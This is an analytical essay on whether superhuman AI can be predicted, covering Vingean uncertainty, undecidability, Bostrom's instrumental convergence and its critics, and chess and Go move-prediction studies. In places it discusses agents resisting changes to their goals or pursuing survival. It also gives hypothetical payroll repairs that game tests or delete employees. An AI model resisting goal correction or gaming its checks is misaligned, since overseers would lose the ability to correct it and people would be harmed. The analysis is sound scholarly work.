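In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that when you call a chess player strong, you are predicting the results of their games, even if you can't predict their moves. He imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so he would guess the same move for both of them in any given position. His belief that Kasparov is better changes only the result he expects. He compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend in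 a strange city. He can't predict which way the friend will turn at any junction, but he is confident that they will get there.

One commenter on the essay found this unremarkable, because someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C also knows how warm the room will be but not when the heating will switch on. The comparison is fair for the airport example but not for chess. The thermostat's owner can't predict the heating because they don't know what the weather will be, whereas both chess players can see the whole board and know all the rules.

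*Vingean uncertainty* means being less sure of a capable agent's next action while being more sure of the final result. A thought experiment shows how odd this is. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, you assign a probability to every legal move. Your probabilities only need to be *calibrated*, which means that Deep Blue plays the moves you call 10 per cent likely about one time in ten. Even a novice can manage this by giving every legal move the same probability, such as 5 per cent each when there are 20. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using the probabilities you would give Deep Blue's moves in the same position.

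Your forecast of RandomBlue's next move is always the same as your forecast of Deep Blue's, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. In Yudkowsky's original version, the random player chose its moves using his guesses about Kasparov's. He expected it to be weaker than he was, because he would always play the move that looked best to him and the random player would do so only some of the time.

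A small example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose there are two possible moves, and ignore draws. Move A keeps the game level, so whoever plays it wins half the time. Move B seems to throw away the queen. You think there is a 5 per cent chance that B wins through some combination you can't see, and that otherwise it loses. Deep Blue can see which is true, and plays B only if it wins. You therefore give B a probability of 5 per cent, and RandomBlue plays it 5 per cent of the time whether it works or not. As far as you can tell, their chances of winning are:

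$$\text{Deep Blue: } 0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0.5 = 0.525$$

$$\text{RandomBlue: } 0.05 \times 0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.5 = 0.4775$$

That is a gap of almost 5 percentage points from a single move, and a game has dozens. If Deep Blue does play B, you should conclude that you have lost. If RandomBlue plays it, you should be 95 per cent sure that you have won. You gave B the same probability in both cases, but Deep Blue's choice depends on how good the move is:

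$$P(\text{Deep Blue plays } a) = P\big(V(a) > V(b) \text{ for every other move } b\big),$$

where $V(a)$ is Deep Blue's estimate of its chance of winning after move $a$. RandomBlue copies the probability on the left without making the comparison on the right.

There is still something puzzling here, because the moves of a chess game settle who wins. If you play the same way against both opponents, the probability of any particular game is a product of probabilities for single moves,

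$$P(\text{game}) = \prod_t P(m_t \mid s_t),$$

where $m_t$ is the move made at turn $t$ and $s_t$ the position before it. Every factor is the same for Deep Blue as for RandomBlue. Someone with unlimited computing power could calculate this product for every possible game, add up the games you lose, and get the same total for both opponents. So if you expect different results, you can't have derived them from your move probabilities.

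Yudkowsky says that the situation is possible only because he is "not logically omniscient", meaning that he doesn't know everything that follows from what he knows. A perfect reasoner would know whether move B wins, and would give it a probability of 0 or 100 per cent. RandomBlue, using those probabilities, would then play as well as Deep Blue. *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point about the chess engine Stockfish. When a stronger player surprises you, you learn a consequence of the rules that you hadn't worked out.

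This reasoning requires some independent evidence that the opponent is strong. As another commenter noted, you can't predict the moves of a player who chooses at random either, and the more its moves surprise you, the more confident you can be of winning. Deep Blue had a record of beating good players. An engineer who sees a bizarre edit from a new AI system may have no such record, in which case she can't tell from the edit alone whether the system saw something she missed or made a mistake.

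### Options nobody thought of

A chess player who can't predict an opponent's next move can still list all the legal ones, but outside games such a list is rarely available. For example, a payroll department might consider three ways of fixing its program, while an AI system might instead change the spelling of employees' names in the database. Arbital uses the term *cognitive uncontainability* for cases where an agent has options that the people predicting it did not or could not think of.

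Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* distinguishes a weak form of this unpredictability from a strong one. In the weak form, people fail to think of an option but could recognise it as a solution if someone showed it to them, as with changing the names in the database. In the strong form, the agent relies on facts that people don't know, so they might not recognise the solution even if they saw it beforehand. Arbital's example is someone in the 11th century trying to cool a house. They would understand a plan to run cold river water over the walls or floor, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because they wouldn't know the physics that makes it work.

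The difference matters to anyone who must approve a system's plans. A manager can review a plan she would never have thought of and still decide whether it is acceptable. Under strong uncontainability, reading the plan isn't enough, so she needs an explanation she can check or a safe way to test the plan.

According to Arbital, superhuman performance in a rich domain, where more computing power keeps producing better solutions, "strongly implies" uncontainability because of Vinge's Principle. This inference seems too hasty. Every move Deep Blue made was on the list of legal moves, so its opponents could see the option and merely misjudged it. The inference is more plausible for long plans, since nobody can list all the ways a game might go over the next 40 moves, let alone all the ways to run a company.

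Yampolskiy quotes two arguments from Arbital for strong uncontainability. The first is that some domains, such as human psychology, are complicated and only partly understood, and past discoveries in them have often been surprising. The second is that people in the 10th century could not have anticipated what people in the 20th century would be able to do, although both had the same kind of brain. This is good evidence that extra knowledge creates options that outsiders can't recognise, but weaker evidence that extra intelligence does so by itself, because a thousand years of trial and error separated the two groups. Arbital also gives the counterargument that some domains are well understood. For example, people know enough chemistry to be confident that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents.

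A system can also surprise people even when it performs worse than they do. Arbital notes that it may search among options that people have trouble searching, and suggests that most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things can be seen this way. A bad repair system might stop the payroll program from crashing by deleting every employee with an accent in their name, which no engineer would have predicted because none would have considered it.

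Some obstacles to prediction do not depend on which agent is more capable. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) notes that agents who expect others to predict them may change their behaviour in response. For example, a penalty taker who expects the goalkeeper to dive left can shoot right, even if the two are equally clever.

Another obstacle is that an agent's past behaviour may not determine what it will do in new circumstances. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies an agent that always picks the option it believes to be best and knows exactly what its options do in the setting where people have observed it. In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and somebody then wants to use it on patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. The paper gives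 two models of the disease that fit all the earlier observations equally well. Under the first, treatment 1 helps 80 per cent of the new patients and treatment 0 helps 20 per cent. Under the second, treatment 1 helps 40 per cent and treatment 0 helps 80 per cent. The AI's choice depends on which model it has learned, and watching it treat the earlier patients cannot show which one that is.

Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* if an observer can rule out at least one of its options and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. The medical AI is neither. Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer who knows only that the situation has changed, and not how, can't rule out any option. An observer with more information can sometimes rule out options that are clearly worse by the agent's own standards. The agent's competence helps here, because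 an incompetent agent might choose those options anyway. If the options ruled out are the dangerous ones, the observer may not need to predict anything more.

### Undecidable programs and predictable patterns

Yampolskiy supports his case with two ideas from computer science. One is Rice's theorem, which concerns properties of what programs do rather than how their code is written. It states that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

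The proof relies on the halting problem. A checker that could tell whether any given program ever prints "Zoë" could also tell whether any program X eventually finishes. It would only need to check a new program that runs X silently and then prints "Zoë", since that program prints the name only if X finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it finishes, so the checker can't exist. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) sets out the general version of this proof, which writers on AI alignment still use.

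The theorem gives little support to the claim that smarter agents are unpredictable. It applies to any program that checks programs in general, even a superintelligence checking very simple ones, so it does not depend on which of the two is more capable. It also rules out only a method that works for every program. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) notes that particular cases can still be settled. For example, one can establish that a one-line program that prints "Zoë" will print "Zoë" without having a universal checker. The difficulty in the proof comes from programs that may run forever. If a chess program has to move within three minutes, one can find out what it will play by running it for three minutes.

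In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They argue that developers should therefore build systems whose architecture guarantees the properties they want, including that the system always stops after a finite number of steps, instead of trying to verify an arbitrary model afterwards. Rice's theorem does not rule out building a capable system this way, though that does not show that anyone can.

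The other idea is *computational irreducibility*, a term from the physicist Stephen Wolfram. A process is irreducible if working out its state after, say, a million steps takes about as much computing as running it for a million steps. If AI systems are like this, nobody can say exactly what one will do without doing roughly as much computing as the system does. This limits exact prediction, but like Rice's theorem it applies to simple systems as well as intelligent ones, and someone can still run the program to find out what it does.

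It also does not rule out less exact predictions. Israeli and Goldenfeld's *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* studies cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change colour in steps according to a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, each cell is black or white, and its next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule gives the next colour for each, so there are $2^8 = 256$ rules. Some produce patterns so complicated that Wolfram thought them irreducible.

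The physicists looked for *coarse-grained* descriptions, which replace each block of cells with a single summary cell. A summary is valid only if it has a rule of its own that never goes wrong:

$$P\big(f_A^{\,T}(a)\big) = f_B\big(P(a)\big).$$

Here $a$ is a row of cells, $f_A$ is the original rule and $P$ is the summary. Running the original rule for $T$ steps and then summarising must give the same answer as summarising first and running the simpler rule $f_B$ once. One of the 256 rules is a crude model of single-lane traffic, in which each black cell is a car that moves forward if the space ahead is empty. Grouping the cells in pairs and counting the cars in each pair gives a map of empty road, flowing traffic and jams. The map shows exactly how the jams develop without tracking each car's position within its pair.

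Israeli and Goldenfeld found valid summaries for 240 of the 256 rules, including some with very complicated behaviour. They couldn't tell whether they had failed with the other 16 for lack of computing power or for some deeper reason. Rule 110, the only one of the 256 proven to be irreducible, has a predictable summary, but a trivial one. A certain pattern of five cells can appear only at the start, so one can predict that it will never come back.

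Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, has a better example, a 14-colour automaton that can carry out any computation. It has a four-colour summary in which nothing ever changes, provided its unspecified entries are filled in suitably. The summary correctly tracks three kinds of lasting structure in the original and ignores everything else. Israeli and Goldenfeld also suggest, based on numerical experiments, that almost all cellular automata have some valid summary if the blocks are large enough.

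Yampolskiy himself cites the earlier of these papers to show that some things remain predictable. It is a good reply to the argument that a system must be unpredictable in every respect because its details are unpredictable, but it doesn't guarantee an answer to any particular question. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that which summaries are valid depends on the system, and an observer can only choose among those. "Everyone gets paid correctly" is a much coarser description of the payroll program than a list of edits, but being coarser doesn't by itself make it predictable.

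## The view that results can be predicted even when decisions cannot

Even someone who hopes to predict only the coarse facts about a superhuman agent needs a reason to think they are predictable. In 1998 several people offered such reasons in reply to Vinge's claim that nobody could know what would happen once superhuman intelligence existed. Hanson, an economist, invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and the argument moved to a public mailing list for two weeks.

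Hanson objected that Vinge, in comparing people to goldfish, put all minds on a single scale and assumed that each can understand only those near or below it. A goldfish doesn't understand people because it can't think abstractly, whereas people can think abstractly, pool what they know and study minds in general. Hanson therefore expected people to grasp the general nature of many minds more capable than their own, just as researchers had learned a lot about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work. In *Incomprehensible Minds*, Hanson (1998) had already complained that comparing people to ants in this way "suggests a terrible failing of our sciences of mind". On this view, the future gets gradually harder to predict the further ahead one looks, but there is no point at which prediction suddenly becomes impossible.

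This argument supports claims about understanding better than claims about prediction. People can understand how a lottery machine works without being able to predict the numbers it will draw. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who also commented, made the general point that understanding something doesn't guarantee that you can predict it.

On the mailing list, the programmer Hal Finney suggested that people might draw a few simple conclusions about superhuman agents without following their thoughts. He gave the example of a butterfly, which has no idea why a person is crossing a field but flies away from any large animal. Its model of people is extremely crude but accurate about what matters to it, since some people do try to catch butterflies. The comparison is less encouraging than it looks, because butterflies evolved their caution over millions of years among large animals, and people have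 no such history with superhuman agents.

### What no agent can do

Nielsen asked what "unpredictable" meant. If it means only that we can't be certain, then almost everything is unpredictable. The word could also mean that we can't even call some futures more likely than others, a much stronger claim that Nielsen thought ridiculous. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but there were good reasons to think it very likely.

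His main argument was that some limits apply to every agent. Physicists think no signal can travel faster than light, partly because special relativity implies that anyone who could send one could also send messages into the past. A signal between Earth and Mars takes at least three minutes each way, so an agent on Earth, however intelligent, can't steer a Mars rover in real time.

Computation also has limits, and Nielsen's example was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of working out what a very large logic circuit will output from a compressed description of it. Each extra bit of description can double the size of the circuit. Computer scientists have proved that, in the worst case, the time an ordinary program needs also grows exponentially with the length of the description. A superintelligence could solve small cases but would run out of time or memory on fairly modest ones.

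People can also discover new limits without new physics. In 1982 two groups of researchers noticed that quantum mechanics forbids any device that copies unknown quantum states. Their proof used only elementary facts known since the 1920s. Nielsen concluded that we can learn a lot about what future technologies won't do without knowing what those technologies are.

Limits like these rule out some results but leave many open. A payroll department can't use the speed of light to predict how an AI system will repair its payroll program. A proof about the worst case also matters little if the agent needs only an approximate answer or can reach its goal without solving the hard problem. Nielsen was unsure how much anyone could say about future social, political and economic institutions.

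Others in the debate thought that economics would constrain superhuman agents. The philosopher Max More argued that even a very fast mind would have to wait for the results of experiments, and would need money and the cooperation of slower people and organisations. Suppose researchers take 1,000 days to develop a drug, spending 600 thinking and 400 waiting for trials. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster would do the thinking in 0.6 days but still wait 400 days for the trials, so it would finish only about two and a half times as fast. You could forecast this speedup without knowing how the mind works.

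The forecast would fail if the mind found a way to succeed with fewer trials, so this limit is less certain than the one set by the speed of light. Vinge similarly doubted whether superhuman agents would keep needing people, because he thought it plausible that they would soon have their own infrastructure.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if several independent agents compete with one another, economic rationality should make some of their behaviour predictable. For example, a company that always pays twice the going rate for electricity will tend to lose out to one that doesn't, whatever the companies sell and however clever the agents that run them. But Bostrom suspected that there might not be several competing agents, in which case this argument would not apply.

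### From "unknowable" to "less understandable"

Bostrom thought the future was predictable mainly because people would create the first superintelligence and so would have a chance to decide what it valued. It would then use its abilities to make the world fit those values. A forecaster could list the values that influential people were likely to hold at the time and work out where each would lead. Bostrom added that if the future were unknowable, nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well, because nobody could foresee the effects of trying.

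He admitted that even if we knew what a superintelligence valued, we might not be able to predict much about the outcome. If you knew that it would maximise the total amount of pleasure in the universe, you might not be able to work out which arrangement of matter would do that, let alone imagine what it would be like to live there.

In his reply, Vinge reduced his position to two claims, that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for a few more years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He said he had no decisive argument against Hanson, and that over the previous five or ten years he had found a more moderate view increasingly plausible. He could imagine a superhuman mind with extraordinarily good intuition but a conscious part no deeper than a person's. However, he still leaned intuitively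 towards the stronger claim.

Vinge also conceded to Nielsen that some clear goals are unattainable. He had once suggested that superhuman agents might be able to achieve any goal a person could state, provided that success could be measured objectively.

Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, a post to the mailing list, found little to object to in the new wording and said the remaining dispute was about timing. Most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants a billion years from now might be very hard to imagine, but Vinge expected something similar within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Nine days later Hanson gave up trying to keep the debate focused. In his second post headed *Singularity* (1998), he complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". The complaint seems fair. The narrower claim is easy to accept mainly because it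 rules out so little. Progress could be less understandable than in the past whether its results remained largely predictable or became a complete mystery.

### Bostrom's three routes

Fourteen years later, Bostrom returned to the problem in more detail in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He now started from what he called the *orthogonality thesis*, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal (a goal an agent pursues for its own sake). A brilliant agent could care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. We therefore can't predict what an agent will try to do from its intelligence, but Bostrom described three other ways to predict it.

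The most direct basis for prediction is *design competence*. If we know who will build an agent and what goal they want it to have, and they can give it that goal stably, we can predict even before it exists that it will pursue the goal. The more intelligent the agent is, the more resourceful it will be. The prediction fails if the developers make a mistake, and their intentions are not evidence that they got it right. For example, a company may want its payroll program to pay everyone correctly and end up with a system whose only goal is to make the tests pass.

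Another route is *inheritance*. Researchers might one day scan a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. The copy might share the original person's motives, and keep some of them even after further changes made it superintelligent. A forecaster using this route has to know what the person wanted and how faithfully the copying preserved it. Bostrom warns that the copying, or later running or enhancing the copy, could easily corrupt its goals.

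Inheritance is the only route that predicts the agent's motives from a human's. To predict from design competence, a forecaster must know the developers' plans, but they could choose a goal that no person has ever had. Even inheritance makes little use of expert performance. If somebody copied a conscientious payroll engineer and made the copy vastly more intelligent, it might still care that everyone gets paid, but there would be no reason to expect it to repair the program the way the engineer used to. Inheritance is a much weaker basis for predicting current language models, because they blend so many writers that a forecaster can't assume they share any particular writer's motives.

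The last route, *convergent instrumental reasons*, needs the least information. Some things are useful for almost any goal, so we may be able to predict that an agent will pursue them without knowing what it ultimately wants. Bostrom compares this to filing a tax return. People have no natural drive to do it, but failing to file causes trouble that interferes with many other things they want. *Instrumental convergence* is his claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same intermediate goals.

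Survival is one example, because an agent can usually do more to achieve a future goal if it still exists, even if it doesn't value its own existence. An agent is also more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from changing them. Bostrom thinks keeping the same goals is in a sense more fundamental than survival, because a program that can copy itself need not care what happens to any one copy as long as something with the same goals keeps running. His other examples are self-improvement, better technology and more resources.

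There are exceptions. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it enough to make deals. It might also drop part of a complicated goal if storing that part would use more resources than the part is ever likely to be worth.

Bostrom expects this method to become more useful as agents become more intelligent, because they are more likely to notice what would help them. A simple program might never discover that it could achieve far more by running on a second computer. Predictions of an agent's exact actions tend to get worse as it improves, so if Bostrom is right, forecasters could rely on convergent reasons when human experts are no longer a good model.

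### An agent with random desires

Something can be useful to have but not worth pursuing. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that a billion dollars would help him achieve his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. To find out what a superintelligent agent would pursue, he imagines one called Sia, gives her random desires, and asks which choices those desires would favour.

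In this model, a *world* is a complete way that things might turn out, including what Sia did to bring it about. Each world $W$ gets a number $D(W)$, which is how much Sia likes it. Gallow draws these numbers independently, from distributions that are symmetric around the same average, so no world has an advantage at the start. If act $A$ leads to world $W$ with probability $P_A(W)$, its expected value to Sia is

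$$EU(A) = \sum_W P_A(W)\,D(W),$$

and she chooses the act for which this is highest.

When Sia makes a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either. For any set of desires that favours one act, an equally likely set with her likes and dislikes reversed favours the other. So if she has to decide once and for all whether to gather resources, we cannot predict her choice better than chance.

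A bias appears when there are three or more acts. Suppose that the numbers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected value of act $A$ then has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}.$$

This is largest when the act leads to one world for certain. If it could lead to many worlds, good and bad ones tend to cancel out, and the act is less likely to be the best or worst available. In Gallow's illustration, Sia chooses among three acts with probabilities of 38, 33 and 29 per cent. The formula gives the same figures if one act leads to a single known world, a second to either of two worlds with equal probability, and a third to any of four. Sia therefore slightly favours acts that leave less to chance. Gallow also proves that when there are three acts, each has at least a 25 per cent chance of being chosen, so an observer can't rule any of them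 out.

Larger biases appear when one choice leads to others. Suppose that there are ten prizes, and Sia can either take one today, which ends the game, or wait for a different one tomorrow. Today's prize is her favourite only one time in ten, so she will wait nine times in ten. She also tends to keep her desires. Suppose that she can later choose between two things, $a$ and $b$, if she keeps her desires, but knows that she will choose $a$ if she changes them. She keeps her desires in two of the three worlds she could end up in, so the probability that she keeps them is two thirds.

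Goal preservation is therefore the one item on Bostrom's list that Gallow's model supports. Gallow uses a counterexample to show that survival does not follow from the preference for having more choices later. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, while many begin with a round of roulette. Since her desires are random, she has no reason to dislike worlds in which she dies, so, all else being equal, she will probably choose roulette.

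Gallow finds no general bias towards self-improvement, technology or resources either. Self-improvement may even leave more to chance, because Sia can't be sure what she would choose afterwards.

A defender of Bostrom could reply that nobody gives AI systems random desires. Gallow acknowledges that a system trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task, and sets the objection aside. Random desires are also very different from what we usually call a goal. Sia might love a world where the payroll is correct and the office clock is a minute slow, but hate the same world if the clock were right. An agent that wants the payroll to be correct is indifferent to almost all such details.

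Earlier formal work on convergence, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares and by Turner and colleagues, described worlds in less detail, so an agent could reach the same world through different acts. Gallow thinks this leaves out something important, since an agent that loves calculating the digits of pi might not want to stop to gather resources. The objection is reasonable, but it matters less for agents that care only about the end result.

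Another reply uses Gallow's own results. Suppose Sia could later choose among ten projects if she had money, and only two if she didn't. If how much she likes each of the twelve resulting worlds is independent of how much she likes the others, her favourite is among the ten five times out of six, so she will probably get the money. Gallow accepts that keeping options open and acquiring resources may overlap in particular decisions. How often they do is an empirical question outside the model, which assigns probabilities to Sia's desires but not to the decisions she will face.

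### More resources than what?

A different objection concerns what it means for an action to help with a goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin considers the idea that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. To apply this, we have to say what we are comparing the action with, and the obvious answers give wrong results. Suppose a job applicant is certain to get the job if he writes to either the head of department or the dean, and would write to the dean if he didn't write to the head. Writing to the head guarantees him the job, but it doesn't improve his chances compared with what he would otherwise have done.

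Sharadin's solution is to name the alternative every time. Getting extreme amounts of resources rather than moderate amounts promotes a goal $G$ only if

$$P(G \mid \text{extreme}) > P(G \mid \text{moderate}).$$

Bostrom's claim then has two readings. The first is that extreme resources are better than none for almost any goal. This is true, but it is dangerous only if an agent has to choose between the two. Sharadin notes that almost any goal gives Brett a reason to eat people rather than poison, and that this is no reason to fear him. The second reading, that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to prefer extreme resources to moderate ones, would be much more worrying, but Sharadin argues that it is false. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now is just as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

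A second dollar covers nearly all of the risk of losing the first, for example down a drain, so money beyond that can help only a little. Earning a million dollars first would also delay getting the gum by years.

The objection is weaker against goals that have no natural end. An agent calculating digits of pi, one of Bostrom's own examples, could always calculate more with more computers. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most of a superintelligence's goals would be like this, and that Bostrom's argument was supposed to work without knowing the goals. He seems to be right about the general argument, but a forecaster often knows something about the goal. If a company tells an agent to increase its profits indefinitely, moderate resources will never be enough, and the forecaster can expect the agent to look for more. Sharadin would add that a reason to seek resources may be very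 weak, and other reasons could then easily outweigh it.

Convergent reasons let a forecaster predict some of the steps an agent will take towards a goal, but the forecaster still needs to know roughly what the goal is. The prediction is safest where the agent is likely to need those steps and can take them with little effort.

### What a forecast of results needs

Carlsen could be sure of losing to his phone because he already knew that the chess program's goal was to win, that it had a strong record of winning, and that it could only make legal moves. Outside games, a forecaster has to establish a system's goal, how good it is at achieving that goal, and what actions it can take.

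Predicting results from a goal requires knowing the goal the agent really pursues. Someone who correctly predicts that the payroll system will pass its tests may still be wrong about whether it will print Zoë's name properly. A real goal can also be too vague to support a useful prediction, as with the instruction to maximise pleasure.

The agent also has to be competent at that particular task and against the opposition it will face. Carlsen would have been wrong to concede a chess game to ChatGPT in 2025, however well it answered questions about science. If two copies of the same superhuman engine play each other, knowing that both are designed to win and are extremely good gives us no reason to expect either one to win.

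Limits on what a system can do are perhaps the easiest to misjudge. The belief that no program could give a master a rook was based on what strong players could do with an extra rook against each other, and the Jerusalem games undermined it. The rules of chess are a different kind of limit, and nobody expected the engine to win by making an illegal move. Similarly, having no connection to the bank limits the payroll system much more firmly than a password that no engineer has managed to guess.

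## Whether expert moves predict superhuman moves in chess and Go

The Deep Blue argument leaves open how many of a stronger player's moves an expert would fail to predict. Chess and Go are the best domains for measuring this because researchers can count those moves.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) explains why chess suits this kind of study. Programs have been clearly superhuman since about 2005, so weak play on their part doesn't limit the comparison. People played over a billion games online in 2019 alone, and the records contain every position, every move and the time each player took. Ratings measure each player's strength, from beginner to world champion. Every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, so it is clear who did better.

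### How often people and engines agree

The usual measure is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which a predictor picks the move the player made. If an engine always predicts the move it would play itself, and is right 45 per cent of the time, then the player's moves would also have predicted the engine's 45 per cent of the time. Records of human games therefore also show how well a player's moves would have predicted the engine's, but only in positions that people reached against each other. Engines playing each other reach different positions.

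McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg took their test games from Lichess players rated between 1100 and 1900, when the site's average was 1525. They left out opening moves, which many people memorise, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left. Versions of Stockfish matched between 33 and 41 per cent of the players' moves, and the best version of Leela matched 46 per cent.

Chess sites weaken Stockfish by limiting how many moves ahead it searches. This makes it easier to beat, but the strongest versions still best predicted the moves of players at almost every level. An engine with the same results as a 1500-rated player therefore makes quite different moves from such a player.

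To predict human moves better, the researchers built Maia, which uses AlphaZero's design but learns from human games instead of playing against itself. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million games by players of about the same strength. Each version was most accurate for players near the level it had learned from, and the highest accuracy was 52.9 per cent. Letting Maia search ahead lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, although searching makes AlphaZero much stronger.

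Progress since then has been slow. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compared several systems on the same 884,049 positions. The original Maia scored 51.6 per cent, its successor Maia-2 scored 52.0, a much larger system called Allie scored 55.9, and the paper's own Maia-3 scored 57.1. GPT-3.5, a general language model, beat Maia-2 with 53.7 per cent. Another recent system, *Otter* (2026), uses the history of the game and the players' timing as well as the position. It predicted 55.2 per cent of moves in its own test, and a version that saw only the position predicted 47.6 per cent.

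*Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out that the same amateur doesn't always make the same move in the same position, so no predictor can get close to 100 per cent accuracy.

Engines are also bad at predicting each other. In McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's positions, the strongest versions of Leela and Stockfish chose the same move only 47 per cent of the time. Leela agreed more often, 63 per cent of the time, with the Maia trained on 1900-rated players, which is far weaker than either engine. Leela and Maia share a design, which probably explains some of this. Still, a low match rate between a human and an engine can't be due only to the human being weaker, since another very strong engine may do no better. Often several moves are good. *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* (Regan, 2024) estimates that 8 to 10 per cent of positions have more than one optimal move,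 and in many others the best moves are nearly equal.

Searching ahead helps to predict the very best players' moves. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) combined Maia-3's predictions with Stockfish's evaluations of the most likely moves and some information about each player's style. This raised accuracy from 61.1 to 68.4 per cent for Lichess players rated above 3000, but hardly changed it for those rated 2500 to 2800. Carlson first had to remove engine accounts and suspected cheats, because otherwise he would partly have been using one engine to predict another. These accounts had supplied at least 76 per cent of the moves in his raw samples above 3000.

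In Go, too, search improved predictions of professionals' moves but not amateurs'. It helped about as much with professional games from 2014–15, before any program had beaten a top professional, as with games from 2025. This somewhat supports using experts as a model, because players who calculate well tend to choose the moves that search selects, even if they have never seen the engine.

### Obvious moves and critical ones

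If your opponent takes your queen and you can take theirs in return, you usually should, and both a beginner and a superhuman engine will do so. Their agreement on such a move is no evidence that they choose moves in the same way.

This problem comes up whenever someone suspects a chess player of secretly using an engine. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and International Master who investigates such cases, works from the principle that the bigger the gap in value between the best move and the next best, the more likely a strong player is to find the best move (*Chess Research and Public Interests*, 2026). He counts a move as forced if the next-best move would be a catastrophe.

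The best chess players usually choose the engine's move about six times in ten, even counting the easy moves. This estimate follows from Regan's comments in The Spectrum's *From ‘toilet-gate’ to anal beads* on Carlsen's 2022 loss to the 19-year-old Hans Niemann. Niemann matched the engine on 71 per cent of his moves, which Regan said was about ten points more than someone of Carlsen's class usually manages. But the game had so many standout moves that Regan's model projected 69 per cent. Forced moves can also raise the match rate in a single game. In 2006 a rival's team accused the world champion Vladimir Kramnik of cheating because over 80 per cent of his moves in one game matched an engine's. ChessBase's *Is Hans Niemann cheating?* reports that the figure looked normal once Regan set aside the forced moves.

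Thinking times also show how much positions vary in difficulty. In the 2024 Candidates tournaments, which select challengers for the world titles, the players' average rating was 2627. Regan found that the moves they made within five seconds were of a standard well above 3000, higher than any human's overall rating. When they thought for ten minutes or more, their standard fell to about 2200, presumably because they spent the most time on the positions they found hardest.

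Carlson's data make it possible to look at some of the hard positions separately. He picked out those in which the move that a human-imitating model considered most likely was clearly inferior, by at least the value of a pawn in chess or one point of territory in Go. In these positions an expert can't rely on the natural move. The table gives the share of positions in which players chose the engine's favourite:

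| Positions | Chess players rated 2800+ | Go professionals, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural move clearly inferior | 35% (886 of 2,559) | 15% (523 of 3,453) |
| All others | 50% (23,317 of 46,773) | 43% (4,331 of 10,086) |

Part of the drop follows from the definition, because the engine's favourite can't be the natural move in the first row's positions. But those are the positions in which someone would want an expert's help to predict a machine. The chess players usually noticed that something was wrong and avoided the inferior move 69 per cent of the time, but they chose the engine's favourite in only about half of those cases.

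These are mostly fast online games, so the players would probably do better with more time. Also, when Stockfish searched a large sample of these positions more deeply, its top move stayed the same only 68 per cent of the time. Predicting the move it picks after a short search is therefore partly luck, even for a longer search by the same engine.

A few critical moves can still decide a game. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) simulated a cheat who consults a strong engine only at well-chosen moments. When both players were rated about 1500, help with one move raised the cheat's average score from about 0.5 points per game to about 0.7, and help with four raised it to about 0.9. The simulated players were weakened engines, and the gains would probably be somewhat smaller for humans. Even so, someone who predicted all but four of the cheat's moves could be badly wrong about who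 would win.

### Move 37

Go has far more possible moves than chess, and programs overtook the best humans at Go about a decade later than at chess. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo began by imitating people. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, trained a network to predict the human player's move, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. Its predictions were correct 57 per cent of the time. They then improved the network through self-play and combined it with tree search.

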